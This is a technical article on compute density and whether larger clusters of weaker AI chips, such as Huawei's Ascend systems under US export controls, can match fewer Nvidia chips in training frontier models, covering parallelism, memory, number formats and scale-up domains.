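# Compute density and the limits of training frontier AI on larger clusters of weaker chips

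## The dispute over many weak chips and few strong ones

Compute density is a machine's computing speed per unit of a scarce resource, such as per chip, watt, server rack or square millimetre of silicon. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Engineers rate an accelerator by its peak FLOP/s, the maximum number of arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) it can do per second. In theory these ratings add up, so a developer can reach a given total with a few strong chips or many weak ones.

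The choice between many weak chips and few strong ones became political when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Controls on chip-making equipment also keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and in early 2026 these manufacturers still made their AI chips on an older process called 7-nanometre. If enough of these chips can do the work of fewer modern ones, the controls mainly raise China's costs; otherwise, density limits what a developer without the best chips can train at all.

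### Huang's question and ChinaTalk's reply

In *Jensen Huang* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for the controls to Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Patel cited estimates that China, with its 7-nanometre process, has about a tenth of the United States' FLOP/s. Huang answered that AI is "a parallel computing problem" and asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?"

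Much of Huang's argument concerns power. He holds that it is scarce in the United States, so chips there must get the most out of each watt, but that where power is abundant, performance per watt stops mattering and older chips are good enough. He said 7-nanometre chips were equal to Hopper, the Nvidia generation that he said developers had largely used to train the models of the day. Patel objected that the older memory on Chinese chips delivers data much more slowly. "Huawei is a networking company," Huang replied, meaning that the maker of China's Ascend accelerators could connect many chips, much as Nvidia does in the NVL72, a rack that joins 72 of its processors. When Patel put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at a half to a third of that of Nvidia's H200, Huang said that the Chinese use twice as many.

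Huang wanted to sell chips in China, and his critics read the interview with that in mind. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds Huang's position incoherent because it holds both that Nvidia's chips are far better and that worse ones would serve just as well. The two claims are compatible if a buyer can make up for weaker chips by spending more, and Huang more or less said this about his own company. He told Patel that Nvidia had no reason to go back to 7 nanometres, but would do so "in a heartbeat" if the supply of leading-edge chips could never grow again. Mowshowitz's better objection is that Huang describes China as having empty, fully powered data centres, which someone would have filled if chips were plentiful. This objection concerns supply and leaves open whether many weaker chips can match fewer strong ones once somebody has them.

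A week after the interview, the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk published *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, which compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents. This unit expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips: 300,000 of the newest, 600,000 H100s and H800s, and 650,000 older ones. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million: 50,000 frontier chips, 450,000 mid-tier chips, and 6.5 million that are older, meant for running finished models, or general-purpose. The average chip in Nvidiana is thus about four and a half times as fast. ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models, that Huaweiopolis cannot, and that more chips would not help.

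The comparison isolates chip strength less well than it seems to, because the two countries also differ in other ways. Nvidiana's best chips are close together in a few purpose-built data centres, while Huaweiopolis's are spread across several clusters. Most of the 7 million chips are also hardware that nobody would choose for a frontier training run. A country with the same total in identical weak chips, well connected and in one place, would be a harder case for the argument.

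ChinaTalk gives three reasons why equal totals hide unequal abilities, and they are not equally strong.

The first objection concerns number formats. Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with roughly doubles its speed. Hopper chips go down to 8 bits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can also compute with 4. Analysts usually count compute at 8 bits, which leaves out Blackwell's extra speed at 4 bits. The objection is fair where developers train at 4 bits, as ChinaTalk says they now do, but it only concerns how compute is counted. If an analyst measures both countries' compute in the format the training run will use, the totals are no longer equal, but that does not settle whether equal totals would be equally useful for training.

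The next reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip's own memory delivers stored values to its arithmetic units. ChinaTalk bases this argument mostly on inference, the running of a finished model. An inference chip may fetch billions of values and do only a few calculations with each, so its arithmetic units sit idle. During training, a chip processes a lot of text at once and reuses each value many times before fetching another. Slow memory therefore still slows training, but much less than it slows inference.

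The network bandwidth argument applies most directly to training. Data travel more slowly between chips than inside one. A cluster of weak chips has to spread the same work over more chips, so it exchanges data between them more often, and the chips may have to wait during these exchanges. ChinaTalk expects each additional chip to improve performance less than the one before, until adding more brings no improvement.

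The commentator Liao takes a position between these two in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*. He accepts nearly all of ChinaTalk's physics but compares whole systems rather than single chips. He agrees that weak chips on an ordinary network would waste most of their speed, but argues that Huawei builds systems in which hundreds of chips share links fast enough to work almost as one machine. By his figures, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, has a peak of about 300 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, against about 180 for the NVL72. It also has more memory bandwidth for its speed, about 4.1 terabytes per second for each petaFLOP/s against 3.2, which counts against ChinaTalk's second reason. However, these figures are specifications rather than training results, and Liao himself says it remains unproven how stable such systems are over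 long runs and how much of their speed users can get out of them.

The participants disagree about how many FLOP/s of weak hardware replace one FLOP/s of strong hardware, though none of them denies that a developer can combine weak chips. Huang talks as if the ratio were close to one and electricity were the only added cost. ChinaTalk expects the ratio to rise without limit as the cluster grows, and Liao thinks that engineers can lower it.

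### Clusters and the training step

An accelerator shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. A server holds several accelerators, commonly eight, and ordinary processors. A rack is a cabinet of servers that share power and cooling, and a cluster is a set of racks on one network that can work on a single job. Links generally get slower with distance. Very fast links connect the chips in a server, or in newer designs a whole rack or several racks, to form a scale-up domain, a group that can share the work of a single neural network layer. A slower scale-out network joins these domains into the cluster.

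The model itself consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. A frontier model is too large to train on one chip, so a group of chips holds a full copy between them. Such a group is a data-parallel replica, and a cluster runs many replicas side by side. In synchronous training, the usual method, one step goes as follows:

1. Each replica takes its own share of a batch of text and runs it forward through the layers to predict every next word. Chips that share a layer swap intermediate results as they go.
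2. The replica compares its predictions with the real text and works backwards through the layers. This yields the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
3. The replicas exchange their gradients and average them, largely over the scale-out network.
4. Every replica applies the same averaged change to its parameters. All copies are identical again, and the next step can begin.

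A run repeats this process many thousands of times. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which it can resume after a failure.

No replica can start the next step until all of them are ready, so the slowest chip or link delays the rest. If the chips compute for eight seconds and then wait two seconds for gradients, the cluster loses a fifth of its speed, whatever its size. Engineers reduce the wait by sending the first gradients while the chips compute the rest, which works as long as computing takes longer than sending. Faster chips finish computing sooner, which leaves less time to send gradients during the computation, so a cluster of strong chips needs a good network too.

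In synchronous training, replicas wait for one another, so a late gradient delays the step but does not change the resulting update. A slow network therefore makes training take longer without causing the failure described in ChinaTalk's most drastic claim, that gradient updates arrive late and out of step until the model stops learning. Something like that failure can happen in asynchronous training, where replicas continue without waiting.

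### What density measures

Compute density, in its plain sense, means speed per chip. The dispute depends on this sense because a chip's speed determines how many chips must take part in each training step. By Liao's figures, a processor in the NVL72 reaches 2.5 petaFLOP/s and an Ascend 910C in the CloudMatrix reaches about 0.8, a little under a third as much.

The same two machines differ less in speed per watt than in speed per chip. The CloudMatrix draws about 559 kilowatts and delivers 0.54 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, while the NVL72 draws about 145 kilowatts and delivers 1.24. The gap shrinks from a factor of 3.2 to 2.3 because each of the weaker chips also draws less power.

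Speed per rack matters because it determines how far apart the chips are and how much cable is needed to connect them. Huawei has announced a larger system, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and a target of 8,000 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 50 petaFLOP/s per cabinet, counting the cabinets that hold network equipment. The NVL72 reaches 180 petaFLOP/s in a single rack, in 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower than 8-bit.

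Speed per area of die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, has legal force. The US export rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out two definitions:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

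performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts each one as two operations. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that use modern, non-planar transistors. Since the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bit length of its numbers gains no TPP. The legal measure therefore excludes much of the advantage described in ChinaTalk's first reason.

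In the February 2025 text, the strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in that category. If the same chip were spread over 800 square millimetres, its density would be 5.0 and it would fall into the category below. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the speed limit by joining several small, dense chips. The test makes sense only if joining chips works tolerably well, so the regulators are closer to Huang on this point than one would expect from the politics.

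Policy has since begun to count other quantities as well. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can seek case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and they must also state interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, adds a limit on the combined TPP of many chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule still applies to chips in the same legal classification. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. About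 570 chips with a TPP just under 21,000 would reach that total, as would 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800.

### Useful compute, and two clusters

A single equation separates the claims in the dispute. The arithmetic that a training run gets to use is

C = N × P × U × E × T

where C is useful compute in FLOP and the other letters have these meanings:

| Factor | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
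| N | Number of chips | Chip supply, money, electric power |
| P | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Chip design, manufacturing process, number format |
| U | Model FLOP utilisation (MFU): the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into the arithmetic the model requires | Traffic between chips, size of the scale-up domain, memory bandwidth |
| E | Effective training time: the share of elapsed time in which the run makes lasting progress | Failures, restart time, checkpoints, silent data corruption (wrong results from faulty hardware that raise no error) |
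| T | Duration of the run in seconds | The developer's patience and schedule |

Engineers can calculate U from a single uninterrupted step. If the model requires F operations per step and the step lasts t seconds, then U = F ÷ (N × P × t). Waiting lengthens t and so lowers U.

Two hypothetical clusters can isolate the effect of chip strength from the other differences between the countries ChinaTalk discusses. Cluster A has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Cluster B has 300,000 chips, each a third as fast, roughly the ratio Patel and Liao give for Huawei's chip against Nvidia's. Each cluster occupies one site, uses one kind of chip and trains the same model synchronously. N × P is 10²⁰ FLOP/s for both. With a U of 0.4 and an E of 0.9, chosen only for illustration, either cluster would deliver about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Any real difference between them must therefore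 come from U and E, or from the time and money B's owner spends to compensate for lower U or E.

Unlike Cluster B, a cluster with Huang's numbers would have some margin. With four times as many chips as A, each a third as fast, its nominal speed would be a third higher, so it could run at an efficiency a quarter lower than A's and still match A. With ten times as many chips, its efficiency could be 70 per cent lower.

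Adding chips may also lower U and E, and ChinaTalk's argument depends on this effect. When a developer doubles N, useful compute C doubles only if U × E stays the same. If U × E falls by a tenth, C rises by a factor of 1.8. If it falls by half, C does not rise at all, and the cluster has reached the point at which ChinaTalk says more chips are useless. Networks are slower than memory, but that alone does not show that U × E falls so steeply at the sizes developers care about. That would have to be measured or derived from the cluster's design.

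The limits on batch size can affect either C or U in the equation. A developer can keep more chips busy by enlarging the batch, but beyond the critical batch size, extra data per step hardly reduces the number of steps the model needs. The extra arithmetic counts in full towards C but barely improves the model, so the run needs a larger C to reach the same result. If the developer adds chips but holds the batch fixed, each chip has less to calculate between exchanges, and U falls.

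## What it costs to split a model across more chips

How far utilisation falls on a larger cluster of weaker chips depends on what the chips have to send one another, which depends on how the developer divides the work. Developers usually combine several of four methods: data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism divides the batch among replicas, which average their gradients once per step. The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each replica processes. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each chip must receive about two numbers for every gradient it holds, because it needs both the other chips' contributions and the finished average. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters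 and fetches the rest shortly before it needs them.

Each layer of a language model multiplies intermediate results, called activations, by large matrices of parameters. Tensor parallelism splits these matrices across chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of a matrix, they must gather the activations before multiplying and combine their partial results afterwards. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, for every piece of text.

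Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages. Stages exchange activations only at their boundaries, which keeps network traffic low, but chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Developers shorten this idle time by splitting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and m microbatches, the chips idle for (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m) of the time. With 64 microbatches, that is 19 per cent for 16 stages and 42 per cent for 48, so a developer who used three times as many chips to run three times as many stages would lose a lot of time even on a perfect network. Newer schedules avoid the idle time but need at least 2p − 1 microbatches, which makes each microbatch smaller.

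Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so in every mixture-of-experts layer the tokens' activations travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. This works well as long as the chips share fast links. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which concerns running models rather than training them, reports that bandwidth per chip drops from 900 to 50 gigabytes per second when a group of experts spans more than one eight-chip server.

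### What calculation can hide

Chips can send data while they calculate, so a data exchange lengthens the training step only if the next calculation needs its result or if the exchange takes longer than the calculation running alongside it.

Chips can easily exchange gradients while they keep computing, because a layer's averaged gradient isn't needed until the end of the step. Tensor parallelism's communication is much harder to overlap with computation, since the next multiplication usually cannot begin until the exchange is complete. @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* ranks tensor parallelism as the least tolerant of slow networks and pipeline and fully sharded data parallelism as the most tolerant, with expert parallelism in between.

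*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long chips would wait for data while training a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters on 1.67 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, with 72 chips to a rack. In the forward pass, each layer takes 133 milliseconds to calculate, and the chips then wait 8.2 milliseconds for tensor traffic and 2.2 milliseconds for pipeline traffic. The largest part of the gradient exchange takes 98 milliseconds, but it runs during the backward calculation, which takes 266 milliseconds, so it adds no waiting. Waiting takes up 5 per cent of a training step.

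Chips training a mixture-of-experts model of the same size spend 20 per cent of the time waiting. Each token uses only two of the model's eight experts, so the chips have less to calculate, but the replicas must still average the gradients of all eight. The exchange takes 112 milliseconds, while the backward calculation takes 90.

When Gherghescu and colleagues slowed the links inside the rack to the speed of those between racks, the share of time spent waiting rose to more than 40 per cent for the ordinary model and 75 per cent for the mixture of experts. These results come from a model of the hardware and are somewhat optimistic. They are based on a speed of 1.8 terabytes per second per chip on the fast links, which matches the 130 terabytes per second that NVIDIA advertises for 72 chips, but this figure adds sending and receiving together. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists 900 gigabytes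 per second per chip. At that speed, waiting would take up about 9 per cent of the time for the ordinary model.

### When chips are k times slower and k times as many

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, derives the point at which communication between chips starts to slow down computation. The same reasoning applies to a cluster of weaker chips.

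Suppose Y chips share a layer that has two matrices of D × H parameters each. Each chip calculates at P FLOP/s and can receive W bytes per second. Each replica processes n tokens per step.

- **Gradients.** The backward calculation takes 8nDH operations, or 8nDH ÷ (YP) seconds. The gradients of the 2DH parameters occupy 4DH bytes in 16-bit numbers. Each chip receives about twice its share of them, which takes 8DH ÷ (YW) seconds.
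- **Activations.** The forward calculation takes 4nDH ÷ (YP) seconds. Each chip receives about 4nD bytes of activations, which takes 4nD ÷ W seconds.

Dividing the time for each exchange by the time for its calculation gives

gradient exchange ÷ backward calculation = P ÷ (nW)

activation exchange ÷ forward calculation = YP ÷ (HW)

Chips can finish exchanging gradients while they are still calculating if the first ratio is below one, which means each replica has more than P ÷ W tokens to process. The second ratio measures waiting time more directly because it is hard to overlap activation transfers with calculation.

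If a developer replaces the chips with k times as many, each k times slower, the cluster's total speed is the same, so the calculation takes as long as before. If the developer uses the extra chips to run more replicas, each replica gets n ÷ k tokens. Each chip still exchanges as many gradients as before, so the exchange takes the same time on equally fast links and k times as long on links that are k times slower. If the developer instead splits each layer across k times as many chips, the same holds for the activations each chip exchanges.

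Adding replicas leaves each chip with fewer tokens to process, which reduces activation traffic, while splitting each layer across more chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters, which reduces gradient traffic. A developer with k times as many chips can therefore do both, using √k times as many replicas and √k times as many chips per layer. Both kinds of traffic per chip then fall by a factor of √k.

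| Use of the extra chips | Traffic per chip | Time if links are equally fast | Time if links are k times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| More replicas | Gradients unchanged | Unchanged | k times as long |
| More chips per layer | Activations unchanged | Unchanged | k times as long |
| Both, in balance | Both fall by √k | Shorter by √k | √k times as long |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find the same square-root rule for tensor parallelism alone when developers cut a matrix into square blocks instead of strips. Developers now mostly cut strips, because blocks help only when very many chips share a layer. Expert traffic scales even better, because its total hardly grows with the number of chips, so the share per chip falls by a factor of nearly k. However, irregular routing and slow links between servers can cancel this advantage.

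Two-dimensional splitting also helps strong chips. For Google's TPU v5p, an accelerator with fast links to its neighbours, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that fully sharded data parallelism needs about 850 tokens per chip in each batch to keep communication from slowing training. Combining it with tensor parallelism lowers this to about 100.

The formulas depend on the number of chips, through n and Y, as well as on the ratio of link speed to chip speed, which enters both through P ÷ W. If weak chips have the same ratio as strong ones, their links are k times slower and the exchange takes √k to k times as long. To keep up in a one-dimensional split, they need links as fast as the strong chips' links, which makes the ratio k times higher. The whole network then has k times the capacity, with k times as many connections to buy, power and maintain. Two-dimensional splitting lowers the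 required capacity to √k times that of the strong chips' network.

The ratio of computing speed to network speed has also worsened among strong chips. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, a server of eight H100s calculates 3.2 times as fast as a server of eight previous-generation A100s, but its connection to other servers is only twice as fast. The smallest square block of a matrix that keeps an eight-chip server busy has therefore grown from about 16,700 to 26,400 parameters on each side.

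### Clusters A and B

Of the two clusters from the previous section, one has 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and the other has 300,000 chips a third as fast, so k = 3. Suppose each cluster trains on batches of 16 million tokens, and the model has the same layers as Falcon-180B, an openly released language model with D = 12,288 and H = 49,152.

A's chips are about as fast as an H100, so we can assume they have the same links, which carry about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction within a group of eight chips. According to the lecture slides *Scaling on GPUs*, each H100 also has a 400-gigabit network card, which adds 50 gigabytes per second for traffic between groups. If each replica in A has 16 pipeline stages of 8 chips, A has 781 replicas with 20,480 tokens each, just above the 20,000 tokens (10¹⁵ ÷ [5 × 10¹⁰]) needed to hide the gradient exchange.

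B also uses 16 stages, but its owner can vary the number of chips per layer. The table shows how long each exchange takes as a percentage of the time for the calculation it accompanies, first with links as fast as A's and then with links a third as fast.

| Arrangement | Gradients, equal links | Activations, equal links | Gradients, slower links | Activations, slower links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
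| A, 8 chips per layer | 98% | 36% | – | – |
| B, 8 chips per layer | 98% | 12% | 293% | 36% |
| B, 16 chips per layer | 49% | 24% | 146% | 72% |
| B, 24 chips per layer | 33% | 36% | 98% | 109% |

We can convert these shares into the length of a step by counting the forward calculation as one unit of time and the backward calculation as two. We assume that chips wait for every activation exchange, which is equally large in both passes, while gradients travel in the background over the slower network. A step then takes 3.7 units on A. With equal links and 8 chips per layer, it takes 3.2 on B, which is slightly faster because it has three times as much total network bandwidth.

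With links a third as fast, B can no longer match A. A step takes 7.2 units with eight chips per layer, because exchanging gradients takes much longer than the calculation, and 5.2 units with 24 chips per layer, because exchanging activations takes longer than the calculation. With 16 chips per layer, a step takes 4.7 units, about a quarter longer than A's. This is a real loss, but B is still far from the point at which adding chips stops helping.

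The calculation overstates the performance of both clusters. It assumes peak arithmetic speed, ignores idle time in the pipeline and spreads the gradient exchange over the whole backward pass. It also assumes that B's groups of 16 or 24 chips stay on the fast links, which is not possible with eight-chip servers.

Actual hardware is closer to the case with slower links. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 752 teraFLOP/s (10¹² FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 2,250 for Nvidia's B200, a ratio of 3.0. For the links between chips, it lists 540 and 1,800 gigabytes per second, a ratio of 3.3. A developer who replaced B200s with three times as many 910Cs would have roughly the same total bandwidth on the fast links, even though the work requires more bandwidth. Compared with the older H100, the 910C is 1.3 times slower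 and its links are 1.7 times slower.

### Memory

ChinaTalk argues that even the best network cannot make up for weak chips, because no network can deliver data to a chip as fast as its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The premise is true, and the gap is wider than ChinaTalk's figures suggest. For eight B200s, it compares 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth with 14.4 terabytes per second of network bandwidth, but the network figure covers only the fast links inside a server and counts both directions. Between servers, each chip's network bandwidth is 50 gigabytes per second, or 1/160 of its memory bandwidth.

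But the network can be slower than the memory because it carries less data. If eight of A's chips run 2,048 tokens through the Falcon layer, each chip calculates for about 0.62 milliseconds. It moves about 450 megabytes to and from HBM, which takes 0.14 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, and receives 100 megabytes from the other chips, which takes 0.22 milliseconds. The link is more than seven times slower than the memory, but its transfer takes less than twice as long. If the chip could send data and calculate at the same time, neither transfer would delay it. ChinaTalk's argument therefore applies to exchanges that chips must wait for, mainly those of tensor and expert parallelism. It applies to gradient exchanges only when a replica has too few tokens for its calculations to last as long as the exchange.

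In the same example, HBM would have to be more than four times slower before it slowed the calculation. Text generation reuses values much less. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a model generating text uses each parameter it reads only about once per conversation in progress. With 30 conversations, the arithmetic units would be busy about a tenth of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has written, involves both kinds of work, so it depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does.

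ChinaTalk's figures for memory bandwidth are mostly right. It gives 3.2 terabytes per second for the Ascend 910C, which agrees with Blablová and Rahman, and 8 for Blackwell, which SemiAnalysis confirms. Its figure of 4.8 for the Hopper series is correct for the later H200 but not for the H100. The 910C, however, has more memory bandwidth relative to its 16-bit speed than the B200 or the H100, with 4.3 terabytes per second for each petaFLOP/s, compared with 3.6 for the B200 and 3.3 for the H100.

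Memory bandwidth can still limit training when a developer cuts a batch into very small microbatches. For every microbatch, a chip has to read its accumulated gradients and write them back, however few tokens the microbatch contains. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that H100s need at least 591 tokens per microbatch to keep this from slowing them down. Cluster A uses 31 microbatches to avoid idle time in its 16 stages, which leaves about 660 tokens in each microbatch. If B uses its extra chips for more replicas, it has only 220 tokens per microbatch. That is enough if each of its chips has as much memory bandwidth as an H100, because a chip that computes a third as fast needs only 197. If memory bandwidth is also a third of an H100's, B again needs 591, far more than it has. In that case, its owner would do better to put more chips on each layer, as long as the links can carry the activations.

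Memory capacity is less of a problem. How To Scale Your Model counts 10 bytes per parameter for the parameters and the running averages that a common training method keeps. Falcon-180B therefore needs at least 1.8 terabytes, which would fit on 23 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or on 15 Ascend 910Cs, which Blablová and Rahman list with 128 gigabytes each. Activations need additional memory, but replicas in large clusters contain far more chips than these minimums, and a cluster with more chips usually has more total memory.

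### Number formats

ChinaTalk gives the B200 about 10 petaFLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, but SemiAnalysis lists Blackwell at 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 10 in FP4, a 4-bit format. ChinaTalk's estimate that a B200 equals about 20,000 car microcontrollers is therefore about double what it should be.

The more important claim is that developers now train new models in FP4. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) shows that this can work. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in FP4 and again in FP8. The FP4 model's loss (its prediction error) was less than 1 per cent higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62 per cent. The FP4 model did somewhat worse in programming, scoring 56.67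 per cent against 59.52 per cent.

However, training diverged when the engineers used FP4 in every linear layer, where most of the multiplication takes place. They recommend keeping about 15 per cent of the network in higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) reports similar instability with an improved method. With all layers in FP4, an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 per cent of layers in BF16, a 16-bit format, it finished a trillion-token run with a loss less than 1.2 per cent above that of a model trained entirely in BF16. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the gap was below 0.81 per cent. The researchers also warn that weaker methods often look better than stronger ones early in training, so short tests cannot establish that a method will work in a long run.

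The layers kept in higher precision reduce the speed gained from FP4. Nvidia's GB200 calculates four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and twice as fast as in FP8. If 15 per cent of the work stays in BF16 and the rest runs in FP4, the whole calculation is 2.8 times as fast as in BF16 alone, but only about 40 per cent faster than in FP8 alone. On the newer GB300, which calculates three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, the gain over FP8 is about 70 per cent. A developer whose chips stop at 8 bits is therefore at a smaller disadvantage than the doubling ChinaTalk describes, at least compared with the GB200.

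FP4 also makes communication harder to hide behind calculation. How To Scale Your Model points out that switching from 16 to 8 bits need not change the limit on tensor parallelism if the chips also send their activations in 8 bits, since calculation and traffic then shrink together. In Nvidia's method, however, chips that share a layer still combine their results in BF16, and replicas average their gradients in 32-bit numbers, twice the length assumed for clusters A and B. The chips finish calculating sooner but have just as much to send, so part of the speed gained from FP4 is lost unless their links also become faster.

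## Linking chips into large, fast groups

With slower links, Cluster B came closest to matching Cluster A when 16 of its chips shared each layer. All 16 need fast links to one another, which an eight-chip server is too small to provide. A larger scale-up domain can provide them, and Huawei builds much larger ones than Nvidia does.

### How a scale-up domain works

In Nvidia's NVL72, switches connect each chip to every other chip in the rack. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, all 72 chips can send and receive at their full 900 gigabytes per second at once, which makes the network non-blocking. Each chip has only a ninth as much bandwidth, 100 gigabytes per second, for traffic that leaves the rack.

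Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack, and how much fits depends on the size of the domain. Suppose 64 chips hold the experts of one layer and every expert receives the same number of tokens. If the chips sit in eight-chip servers, 56 of the 64 are outside any one chip's server, so seven eighths of the activations cross the slower network. At one ninth the speed, the exchange takes about eight times as long as it would inside a single NVL72. Gradients and pipeline traffic tolerate slow links better, so developers move them outside the domain first.

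Tensor parallelism stops benefiting from a larger domain sooner than expert parallelism does. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a test with a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s. Fast links connected the chips in groups of eight, but the engineers split each layer across only four. The model's activations are 12,288 numbers wide, and splitting them eight ways would leave each chip a strip of 1,536, with too little arithmetic for the data it has to move. A domain of hundreds of chips would therefore do little for tensor parallelism in a model of this size.

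Each chip in Google's TPU pods links directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, without central switches. Data for a distant chip pass through the chips in between. Google can join thousands of chips this way, but traffic between distant chips uses capacity on every link along the route.

### Shipping and announced systems

The table compares five scale-up domains as of November 2026. Peak speeds are "dense", meaning they leave out the extra speed some chips reach when many of the numbers are zero.

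| System | Chips | Dense peak (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link per chip, each direction (TB/s) | Power (kW) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 in BF16, 360 in FP8 | 576 | 0.9 | 145 | Shipping |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | About 1,200 in FP8 | 1,584 | 1.8 | About 227 | Shipping |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | About 42,400 in FP8 | – | – | – | In use |
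| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 in BF16 | 1,229 | 0.4 | 559 | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8,000 in FP8 | About 32,800 | 1.0 | – | Announced for the fourth quarter of 2026 |

Most of these figures come from Liao and Epoch AI. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* gives the Blackwell chip's FP8 speed, and gentic.news gives the size of the Ironwood pod and the speed of its chips. Two of the Rubin figures are rough. The peak speed comes from a comparison of Nvidia rack generations on Sun's personal web page. The power figure is extrapolated from an inference test for which *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) lists about 101 kilowatts for 32 chips.

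By these figures, the 160 cabinets of an Atlas 950 would have the same FP8 peak as about 480 Rubin chips, which fit in seven racks. Its link speed is also less comparable with Nvidia's than it appears in the table. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for so many chips, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups joined by another layer of switches. Each chip can send data into this shared network at 1.0 terabyte per second, but the rate at which data reaches a distant chip depends on how crowded the upper levels are. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the machine, which would show how much the network's capacity falls towards the top.

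Mixture-of-experts models could still benefit, because a large domain provides more chips and memory across which to spread the experts. Epoch AI adds that the slower links may matter little for this traffic, citing Huawei's statement that 96 per cent of the messages are two bytes long. That figure can hardly describe the activations, which contain thousands of numbers per token. In training, chips exchange activations for many tokens at once, so bandwidth probably matters more than Huawei's figure implies.

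### CloudMatrix 384

The CloudMatrix 384 is better evidence for the value of system design because it has been built and, according to Epoch AI, its network is non-blocking across all 384 chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes twelve racks of 32 Ascend 910C chips each, with four racks of switches in the middle. The system has 5.3 times as many chips as an NVL72, each about a third as fast, so its BF16 peak is 1.7 times the NVL72's, which Patel and colleagues round up to almost double. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

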